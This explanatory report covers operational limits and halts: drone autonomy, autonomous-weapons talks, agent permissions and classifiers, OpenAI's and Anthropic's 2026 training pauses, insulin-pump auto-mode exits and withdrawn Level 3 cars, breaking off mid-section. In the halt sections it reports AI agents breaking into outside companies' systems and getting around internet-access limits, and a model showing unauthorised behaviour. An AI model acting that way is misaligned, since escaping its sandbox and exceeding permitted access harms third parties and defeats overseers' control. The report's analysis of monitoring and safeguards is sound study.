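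Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit flying its drones manually would need five times as many to reach the same number of targets. These are field estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, but even half that advantage would put commanders under strong pressure to stop relying on the link to a human operator.

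They can do so without giving up human approval. In many of these drones, the operator chooses the target while the link still works, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its final 500 metres in 18 seconds. The operator can't call off the attack if a civilian appears in those seconds, but has still chosen the target. Letting a drone search for its own target after it loses its link is a much more important change, because no person has chosen what it hits.

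Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't block. The fibre keeps a person in control until the end of the attack, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. For short-range attacks, at least, there is therefore less of a trade-off between human approval and a weapon that works under jamming. Over hundreds of kilometres, a fibre is no help, and an approval given early may be hours old by the time the weapon strikes.

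### Predictability and speed

Commanders have their own reasons to want limits. If they can't predict where a weapon will attack, they have to keep their troops and aircraft away from it or leave it switched off. An air defense battery that shoots down friendly aircraft makes the whole air force more cautious. On this argument, a tight limit on area or target type can increase a weapon's military value by making commanders willing to use it. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into lethal operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

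The argument for looser limits is strongest in defence. Suppose 20 drones attack a ship together and will arrive in 60 seconds. An operator who needs 5 seconds to approve each shot can approve 12, and the other 8 get through. An automatic system might stop all 20. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for defence against massed attacks fits this case. But the example assumes that every approaching object is hostile, whereas most of what flew near the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq was friendly.

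An attacker may also gain from speed. The Pentagon revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, which first reported the story, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

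Speed is a weaker argument for removing human approval when an enemy has time to adapt or hide among civilians, because deciding faster doesn't help if the target is misidentified. Removing approval may also save little time. If approval takes 5 seconds but finding the target takes an hour, the attack is only about 0.1% faster without it.

Some delays come from paperwork before combat. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use. It puts the harm from an unnecessary refusal on record,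 as the cost-ratio rule requires. But if approving a system takes less explaining than refusing it, officials have a new reason to approve one that isn't ready.

### The talks in Geneva

A country that limits its own weapons may worry that its enemies won't limit theirs. An international agreement could reduce that worry. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements for a future agreement but leaves open what legal form the agreement would take.

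Campaigners wanted the next conference to start one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). About 100 countries also wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block them.

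The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

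Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They could then write stricter rules without waiting for Russia or the United States, but those rules wouldn't bind countries that stayed out. A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that previously needed human approval attack without it.

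### Suppliers that want limits of their own

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wanted a contractual assurance that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for threats of sabotage by foreign adversaries. The company sued. In October it was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

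Trump's June memorandum goes beyond this dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Mondaq's legal analysis *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

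The Pentagon has good reason to reject a shutdown trigger that a supplier controls. Soldiers could lose a system during a battle because of a software fault, a commercial dispute or an executive's view of the war. The supplier also doesn't answer to voters, who can remove a government that uses weapons badly.

A contract can restrict how the military uses a system without giving the supplier a way to shut the system off. The supplier may also know better than the military where its model fails. If it believes the model can't reliably distinguish a soldier from a civilian, a ban on using the model to choose targets is an ordinary operational limit, and the fact that the military's use is lawful in general doesn't make that use safe. But a supplier might keep such a ban after the model has improved, and the military would have no obvious way to get it lifted. If the limit were tied to a published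 test of target recognition, both sides could check whether it should still apply.

The memorandum still allows deactivation. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Because suppliers are excluded, the armed forces must do the monitoring and correction themselves, including on projects whose officials didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring them.

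## Limits and halts for software agents

The Claude models at the centre of the Pentagon dispute also do ordinary office work as software agents. A software agent is an AI model that acts through computer programs, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and chooses its own next step. Its operational limits mostly restrict what it can access, how much it can spend and what it can do without asking permission.

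### Permissions, budgets and approvals

Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can use. An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete a record, even if somebody tricks it into trying. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

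A budget caps money, time or the number of steps. If the cost of a type of task is normally distributed with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $3, a $10 cap stops half of the tasks before they finish and a $15 cap stops about 5%. Budgets are good at ending loops in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step, but they do little to prevent a single harmful command, such as deleting a database, which may cost less than a cent.

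Under an approval rule, an agent waits for a person to agree before it takes an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before every command and every file change. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. In August 2026 the company changed the default on most of its plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action instead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

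### What approval requests catch

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without looking. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they give plans more thought.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it measured. Partway through each coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

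If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands will stop one for every 7,350 requests they review, on average. At 10 seconds per request, that takes about 20 hours.

Using both checks and letting either one block a command would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The two checks seem to miss some of the same problems, as identical sensors do.

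Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. Researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found that auto mode did much worse, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* In 128 scenarios, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files, it missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). They tested it with an older model, and their scenarios varied in how precisely the user had specified the task, whereas Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode may catch disastrous actions but often miss those that go slightly further than the user wanted.

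The evidence on completed work is weaker. Teams and companies using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes offered for review. But those that switched may already have been more productive, and a pull request isn't always finished work. The alternative to auto mode also wasn't always careful review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and even new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

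### Stopping halfway through a task

Even a low stop rate interrupts many long tasks. If a task has 40 steps and each step has a 2% chance of stopping the agent, then

chance of finishing without interruption = 0.98^40 ≈ 45%

If each step has a 1% chance of triggering a stop, a 40-step task has a 67% chance of finishing without one. For an 80-step task with a 2% chance per step, that falls to 20%. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions include a block. If those sessions averaged 40 steps, the block rate would be about 0.26% per step. Claude usually finds another way to proceed after a block.

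An interruption does more damage when nobody is there to deal with it. OpenAI's Astra model runs with a monitor that can pause a task if it detects unauthorised behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but if another company's software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

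A halt can also leave the work in a state nobody planned for. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and stops halfway. Half the customers are now missing from each database, and starting again may duplicate some of them. If the task includes payments, a restart may charge people twice. Programs and rented servers that the agent started may keep running and costing money after it stops.

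A checkpoint is a saved state from which the agent can resume. The table shows how many steps an agent needs on average, including repeated ones, if each step has a 2% chance of sending it back to its last checkpoint.

| Checkpoints | 40-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 steps | about 2,800 steps |
| Every 10 steps | 45 steps | 224 steps |
| Every step | 41 steps | 204 steps |

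For the short task, checkpoints save about a third of the work at most. Without them, the long task is barely practical.

An undo step reverses changes the agent has already made, so the agent can ask for approval less often. Under the cost-ratio rule, if an unnecessary request counts as 1 unit of harm and a bad command as 1,000, the agent should ask once the chance of harm passes 0.1%. If an undo step reduces the harm from a bad command to 10, the threshold rises to about 9% (1/11). Designers can therefore let agents edit files with a saved history fairly freely and require approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or publishing a document.

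### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that makes the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to override or reverse the system's output, and the design must help them stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on that output too much.

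The Act doesn't define a safe state. An off switch alone would arguably not be enough for the agent moving customer records, because the records would still be split between two databases. A provider could meet the requirement more convincingly by adding an undo step.

High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that edits a company's website would usually fall outside Article 14. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

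### The company halts of 2026

A company can also halt all work with a class of models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided which workloads could resume, one by one.

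On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of two risk levels in its Preparedness Framework. More halts followed. The terms below come from OpenAI for August, from Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* for September, and from NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Astra.

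| Halt at OpenAI | Trigger | Scope | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical level | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Better-protected training environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run | The same | One run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
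| Training and tool use, September | An agent got around limits on internet access | All training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Gap closed and further attempts made to break the controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Too much unauthorised behaviour for a more persistent model | Release of one model | Open-ended from 28 September | Meeting OpenAI's safety "bar" |

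The two training pauses took up about 25 of the 92 days from July to September, so reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models could run roughly 73% of the time. The main loss was probably time, because developers routinely save checkpoints during training and can resume a paused run. However, OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that had got around the internet limits.

The new safeguards continually use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much as the work it checks. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% (1/1.2) of the computing power for the work itself.

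During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI both set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had been met. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

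Anthropic halted less. In late July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

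### Pauses promised in advance

OpenAI wrote the trigger for one of its halts more than a year in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development at that threshold. OpenAI called the halt when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and confirmed on 1 September that it had, so by the company's own assessment the halt wasn't a false alarm.

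In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If two companies followed such a rule and were level, neither would pause, however dangerous their models became.

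The reasoning behind the change is easiest to defend for harm that a competitor would cause anyway. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model three months later, a company that pauses alone delays the harm by three months and may let a less careful company take the lead. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. Pausing those tests prevents that harm whatever rivals do, so keeping up with rivals is a poor reason to continue them.

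Promising in advance to pause helps because the company commits before it knows how much a pause will cost. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, and a delay could be expensive. However, a company can't list every hazard beforehand. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, then building new tests from those failures. OpenAI also set out to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

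A procedure written in advance can cover hazards that are not on any list. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, staff receive an urgent alert when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In September the training run didn't stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. A drill on a harmless run might have exposed both problems earlier.

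## When narrow limits make people stop using a system

Limits can lead people to give up a system that keeps stopping, or not to buy one that works only in rare conditions. Researchers have studied how many patients stopped using the automatic mode of one insulin pump, and why. There is less evidence on cars that drive themselves in slow motorway traffic, but Mercedes-Benz and BMW both withdrew such systems in 2026 and explained their decisions.

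### How the MiniMed 670G leaves automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a steady background dose, called basal insulin, and extra doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose readings. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose within hours, while too little leaves glucose high and harms the body over time.

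Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in September 2016, was the first commercial insulin pump to adjust the basal dose by itself. It does this in Auto Mode, using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body. The patient still enters carbohydrates and fingerstick readings for the boluses.

According to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, the pump stops adjusting the dose if it has delivered its minimum dose for two and a half hours or its maximum for four, if sensor readings have been missing for more than five minutes, or if a fingerstick differs from the sensor by 35% or more. These are sensible warning signs. For instance, if hours of maximum delivery haven't brought glucose down, the tube may be blocked or the sensor wrong.

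The pump then delivers a constant dose, which Medtronic calls Safe Basal, based on the patient's past needs. To restart automatic dosing, the patient usually has to prick a finger and enter the result, and may have to enter another or calibrate the sensor. If the problem persists for 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode. Some alarms, such as one for prolonged high glucose, also make the pump leave Auto Mode.

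Safe Basal makes this a graded limit, but the fallback can leave the patient worse off. For someone with high glucose, the constant dose is probably lower than the maximum the pump had been giving. After an exit, the pump suspends insulin for low glucose only if patients turn that function on themselves, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*. Someone who sleeps through the exit may have neither automatic dosing nor this protection.

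Exits from automatic mode were frequent, averaging 5.8 a week among children aged 7 to 13 in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*. Another trial, *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, lists 1,194 exits by type. High glucose caused 30% of them, and limits on how long the system could deliver insulin at its maximum or minimum rate caused 28%. Users ended automatic mode themselves in 15% of cases, and the rest had no identified cause.

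### Who gave up automatic mode

Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, followed 92 young people, aged about 16 on average, for their first six months on the 670G. Of these, 28 (30%) gave up Auto Mode, which the researchers defined as using it less than 10% of the time. Those who quit rated difficult sensor calibration, the number of alarms and the time the system took as its worst features. Some were disappointed with their glucose control, and parents mentioned the expense.

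Average use across the group fell from 65.5% of the time in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019). If the 28 who quit were using Auto Mode between 0 and 10% of the time by the sixth month, the other 64 were using it about 70% of the time. More than half of the time spent out of Auto Mode that month therefore came from those who quit, and the rest came from interruptions and breaks among those who continued.

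The group's glucose still improved a little. Time in the recommended range rose from 50.7% to 56.9%. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, fell from 8.7% to 8.4%. But 21 of the 28 who quit also stopped wearing the sensor, so they lost its low-glucose warnings as well as the automatic dosing.

Lal and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, found a similar rate among 79 patients aged 9 to 61. By three months 22 had stopped using Auto Mode, and by one year 26 (33%) had. Sixteen of them blamed sensor problems, three feared low glucose, three had trouble getting supplies, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

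The people who most needed better glucose control were the most likely to quit. In Messer and colleagues' group, the odds of quitting were 2.7 times as high for each additional percentage point of HbA1c at the start. The exit rules may partly explain this, because people whose glucose is often high will reach the high-glucose and maximum-delivery triggers more often, and so face more alarms and fingersticks. This explanation is unproven, and people with high HbA1c may also have found their diabetes harder to manage for other reasons.

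In both studies, patients who spent more time in Auto Mode had lower HbA1c, though the reason is again uncertain. Automatic dosing may have lowered their HbA1c, but patients with steadier glucose would also have had fewer exits.

Fewer patients stopped at other clinics. *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (Endocrine Society, 2019) describes a study in which nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports that only six of 71 children who started on a hybrid closed-loop system gave up automatic mode within six months. The children's starting HbA1c didn't predict who would quit, but so few quit that the study could easily have missed a difference.

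Training may explain some of the difference between clinics, since patients who know how to respond to each alert may find the exits easier to tolerate. But training patients takes staff time that many clinics may not have.

### What changed with the 780G

Medtronic's next pump for these patients, the MiniMed 780G, leaves automatic mode after four hours of dosing based on past needs, instead of 90 minutes, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature*. High glucose is no longer listed as a reason for leaving automatic mode.

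Participants in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial in adolescents and adults, spent over 94% of their time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week. In everyday use, automatic mode was on 94.1% of the time among the 4,120 users in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*. Users left it by choice 0.5 times a week, and the pump ended it 0.4 times a week. They still took an average of 3.4 fingerstick readings a day, so people will evidently tolerate a fair amount of work if the pump rarely interrupts them.

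Comparing 94% with the 51% in Messer and colleagues' group would exaggerate the improvement, because the patients and the support they received differed. *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021) provides the fairest comparison, because its 113 participants used both pumps for 12 weeks each, in random order.

| | 670G | 780G |
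|---|---|---|
| Dosing from past needs before an exit | 90 minutes | 4 hours |
| Time in automatic mode, same participants | 75% | 86% |
| HbA1c afterwards (7.9% at the start) | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Automatic correction boluses | No | Yes |

The results in the table come from Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas user-friendly option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020). The 11 extra percentage points of time in automatic mode amount to about 2.6 hours a day. Bergenstal and colleagues report that participants also spent about 3 percentage points less time with high glucose on the newer pump, and no more time with low glucose.

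The looser exit rule doesn't explain all of the improvement. McDermid explains in *FLAIR* that the 780G gives correction boluses automatically and lets users choose among several glucose targets. Both changes can lower glucose even if time in automatic mode stays the same, and lower glucose would have led to fewer exits under the old rules too. Medtronic also introduced a newer sensor. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* lists the older one, Guardian 3, as requiring calibration, which was one of the main complaints about the 670G.

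*Six-Month Effectiveness of Advanced vs. Standard Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Tornese, Buzzurro and colleagues, 2021), a non-randomised comparison, reported an HbA1c of 7.1% for 24 young people on the 780G and 7.7% for 20 on the 670G. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is three times the one in the crossover trial, but differences between the two small groups may account for some of it.

Waiting longer before an exit could leave a blocked tube or a faulty sensor unnoticed for longer. The 780G trial covered more than 20,000 patient-days without a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin. By the rule of thumb used earlier for crash-free miles, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one case in 18 years of use. That is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase in such a rare event.

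### Cars that drive themselves only in slow traffic

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 were Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away from the road until asked to take over. Drive Pilot needed good weather and a vehicle ahead, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). BMW's system didn't work in rain, in wintry conditions below 3°C, in roadworks or at toll plazas, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

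The table compares them in Germany with the Level 2 system in BMW's iX3. That system steers and changes lanes on motorways, but the driver must keep watching the road.

| | Drive Pilot | Personal Pilot L3 | BMW's Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | May 2022 | March 2024 | 2026 model of the iX3 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h, later 95 | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Price | €6,000 to €9,000 | €5,110 to €6,000 | €1,450 |
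| Driver may look away | Yes | Yes | No |

The Drive Pilot prices come from Génération-NT's *Mercedes-Benz suspend sa conduite autonome de niveau 3 sur la Classe S*, which adds that the system worked only in daylight. BMWBLOG's *BMW 7 Series Facelift Losing Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech* (2026) gives the higher of the two BMW prices. UN Regulation 157 already allowed speeds up to 130 km/h when BMW launched its system, so its 60 km/h limit presumably reflected what the car could do.

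The limits were even tighter in the United States. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Drivers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year.

### What Mercedes and BMW decided

In 2025 Mercedes was still widening Drive Pilot's limits. It raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h on the entire motorway network of more than 13,000 km, and existing owners got the update free, according to Ekovitrin's *Mercedes-Benz Almanya'da 95 km/s Seviye 3 otonom sürüş için onay aldı*. It also announced the faster version for the 2026 S-Class. In January 2026, however, the updated S-Class was reported to be launching without Drive Pilot. Mercedes blamed lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot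 předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

BMW confirmed in March that it was dropping its system from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable". In November, BMW still cited weak demand but was continuing development, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Neither company seems to have published how many customers bought the option or how often they used it.

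BMW and Mercedes are now concentrating on supervised systems that work in more places. BMW plans to bring assisted driving to cities in 2027, with help at junctions and roundabouts. Mercedes' new system also handles city streets, but it won't be available to order in Germany until the first half of 2027.

Reports disagree about whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, intends to focus on Level 4 instead of another Level 3 system. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 version that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but has no launch date.

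### Narrow limits, price or competition?

Buyers pay for the hours in which a system works, which makes it hard to separate the effect of limits from the effect of price:

cost per usable hour = yearly cost / usable hours per year

Suppose a motorist drives 300 hours a year, 40% of it on motorways. Traffic moves slowly enough for 20% of that time, the weather is good enough for 80%, and 70% is in daylight. If these conditions are independent, the system is usable for

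300 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 13 hours a year

At €6,000 spread over five years, each of those hours costs about €89. The cost would fall to about €30 an hour if a higher speed limit made the system usable for 60% of motorway time instead of 20%, or if the price were cut to €2,000. A buyer who refuses to pay €89 an hour might be objecting to the limits, the price or both.

Competition from supervised systems makes this choice harder for manufacturers. BMW's Level 2 system costs about a quarter as much as its Level 3 system and works at more than twice the speed. According to Particle News' *Mercedes-Benz pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, refocuses on city-capable Level 2 assist*, Mercedes offers its new supervised system in the United States at $3,950 for three years. Three years of Drive Pilot cost $7,500 plus hardware. Supervised driving doesn't free the driver to read or watch a film, but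 many people may value a little help on every journey more than complete freedom in an occasional traffic jam.

The increase to 95 km/h is a rough test of whether speed was the main obstacle. If it was, demand should have grown in 2025, but within about a year Mercedes withdrew the system, citing weak demand. The test isn't conclusive, because the weather and daylight restrictions remained and people replace their cars only every few years. S-Class sales were also falling (Padeanu, 2026, *Mercedes Insists The S-Class Remains The Benchmark*), so fewer buyers could choose the option.

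Some reasons for the withdrawals had little to do with customers. According to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, Drive Pilot's computer wasn't powerful enough for even 100 km/h, and Mercedes didn't want to put hardware it couldn't upgrade into the new S-Class. Mercedes had also ended its contract with the supplier of the car's laser sensor. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible for the driving, but at Level 3 the manufacturer is responsible while the system is on. This raises the cost of testing and documentation, as auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* points out.

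Narrow limits were probably the largest obstacle for buyers, because they made even a moderate price high per hour of use. Mercedes' explanation supports this. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers, and Burzer has said the system came too early. But these explanations come from a company that was also struggling with cost and hardware, and without sales figures nobody outside it can check how weak demand was.

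If the limits did lead buyers to choose Level 2, the effect on safety is unclear. A car that would have driven itself at up to 60 km/h may now drive at 130 km/h with a person supervising. BMW uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, but safety still depends on how well people supervise a car when they rarely have to take over.

### Nuisance alarms and bypassed safeguards

A nuisance alarm interrupts the person who hears it without being useful to them. Such alarms can make people stop using a device even when it is paid for. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed 75 children who used glucose sensors. Over two years, 25 stopped using them, and the most common reason, cited by seven, was too many alarms. These children also lost the alarms that would have warned them of real low blood sugar.

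Users can also silence a system's alerts and keep using it. The 670G's alert for a missing fingerstick reading is on by default, but users can turn it off. They will then have fewer interruptions, but the pump may go to Safe Basal and then to Manual Mode without that warning.

Others keep the system on but enter false information. A 780G user who wants a bigger dose than the pump recommends can enter more carbohydrate than they are eating, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. The manufacturer advises against this. The patient may be right about the dose, but the pump's records will then include carbohydrate they didn't eat.

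The same thing happens outside medicine. Plant operators may bypass a safety function that trips too often, and about a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Designers can include such behaviour when they choose a setting:

hazards caught = share of users who keep the safeguard on × share of hazards it catches when on

Suppose a strict setting catches 99% of hazards while on, but 30% of users switch it off, and a looser one catches 90%, but only 5% switch it off. Across all users, the strict setting catches about 69% of hazards (0.70 × 0.99) and the looser one about 86% (0.95 × 0.90). The strict setting would catch more only if fewer than about 14% of users switched it off.

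This calculation assumes that people who switch the safeguard off face the same danger as everyone else. If they face more danger, as Messer and colleagues' findings suggest for the pump, the strict setting does even worse.

But designers shouldn't necessarily remove an annoying alarm. Better sensors can reduce false alarms without missing more hazards, and training may help people respond to the alarms that remain. Designers could also make the safeguard harder to switch off. That may be reasonable in a chemical plant, where a bypass endangers other people, but a patient who can't silence a pump may take it off.

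### What people fall back on

The harm from quitting depends on what people do instead. A patient who leaves Auto Mode returns to manual dosing, and a motorist without Drive Pilot drives the car, both familiar tasks with known risks. The same rate of quitting would be more worrying among programmers who switch off permission checks, which leaves the agent working with less supervision, or plant operators who bypass a trip, which leaves the process running without that protection. In some clinics, a third of patients gave up the 670G's automatic mode, but this figure doesn't show how many programmers or plant operators would switch off a safeguard, because their work and incentives are different.

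Passengers can't switch off a driverless taxi's limits, but they can call another car. The operator may see that they have stopped booking but not know whether the cause was a storm pause, a missing freeway route or the fare. A survey of former riders could help separate these reasons, as Messer and colleagues' questionnaire did for the pump.

Trials before approval may also underestimate how many people quit. The 670G trial in young children lasted three months and required parents to take part, and the children spent a median of 80.6% of the time in Auto Mode. In Messer and colleagues' group, which had no such requirement, 18 of the 28 people who quit did so after the third month.

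## Counting what a stricter limit costs and saves

People still have to travel when a limit makes a driverless taxi unavailable. If they drive themselves, a limit that prevents a taxi crash may lead to a crash by a tired or distracted driver, which the taxi company's record won't include. Judging a limit therefore means counting the injuries on all the journeys people want to make, however they make them.

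### Injuries with and without a limit

Suppose people want to travel 100 million miles. Human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles. A driverless system causes 1 per million on the easy half of those miles, such as dry streets in daylight, and 3 per million on the hard half, such as wet roads at night.

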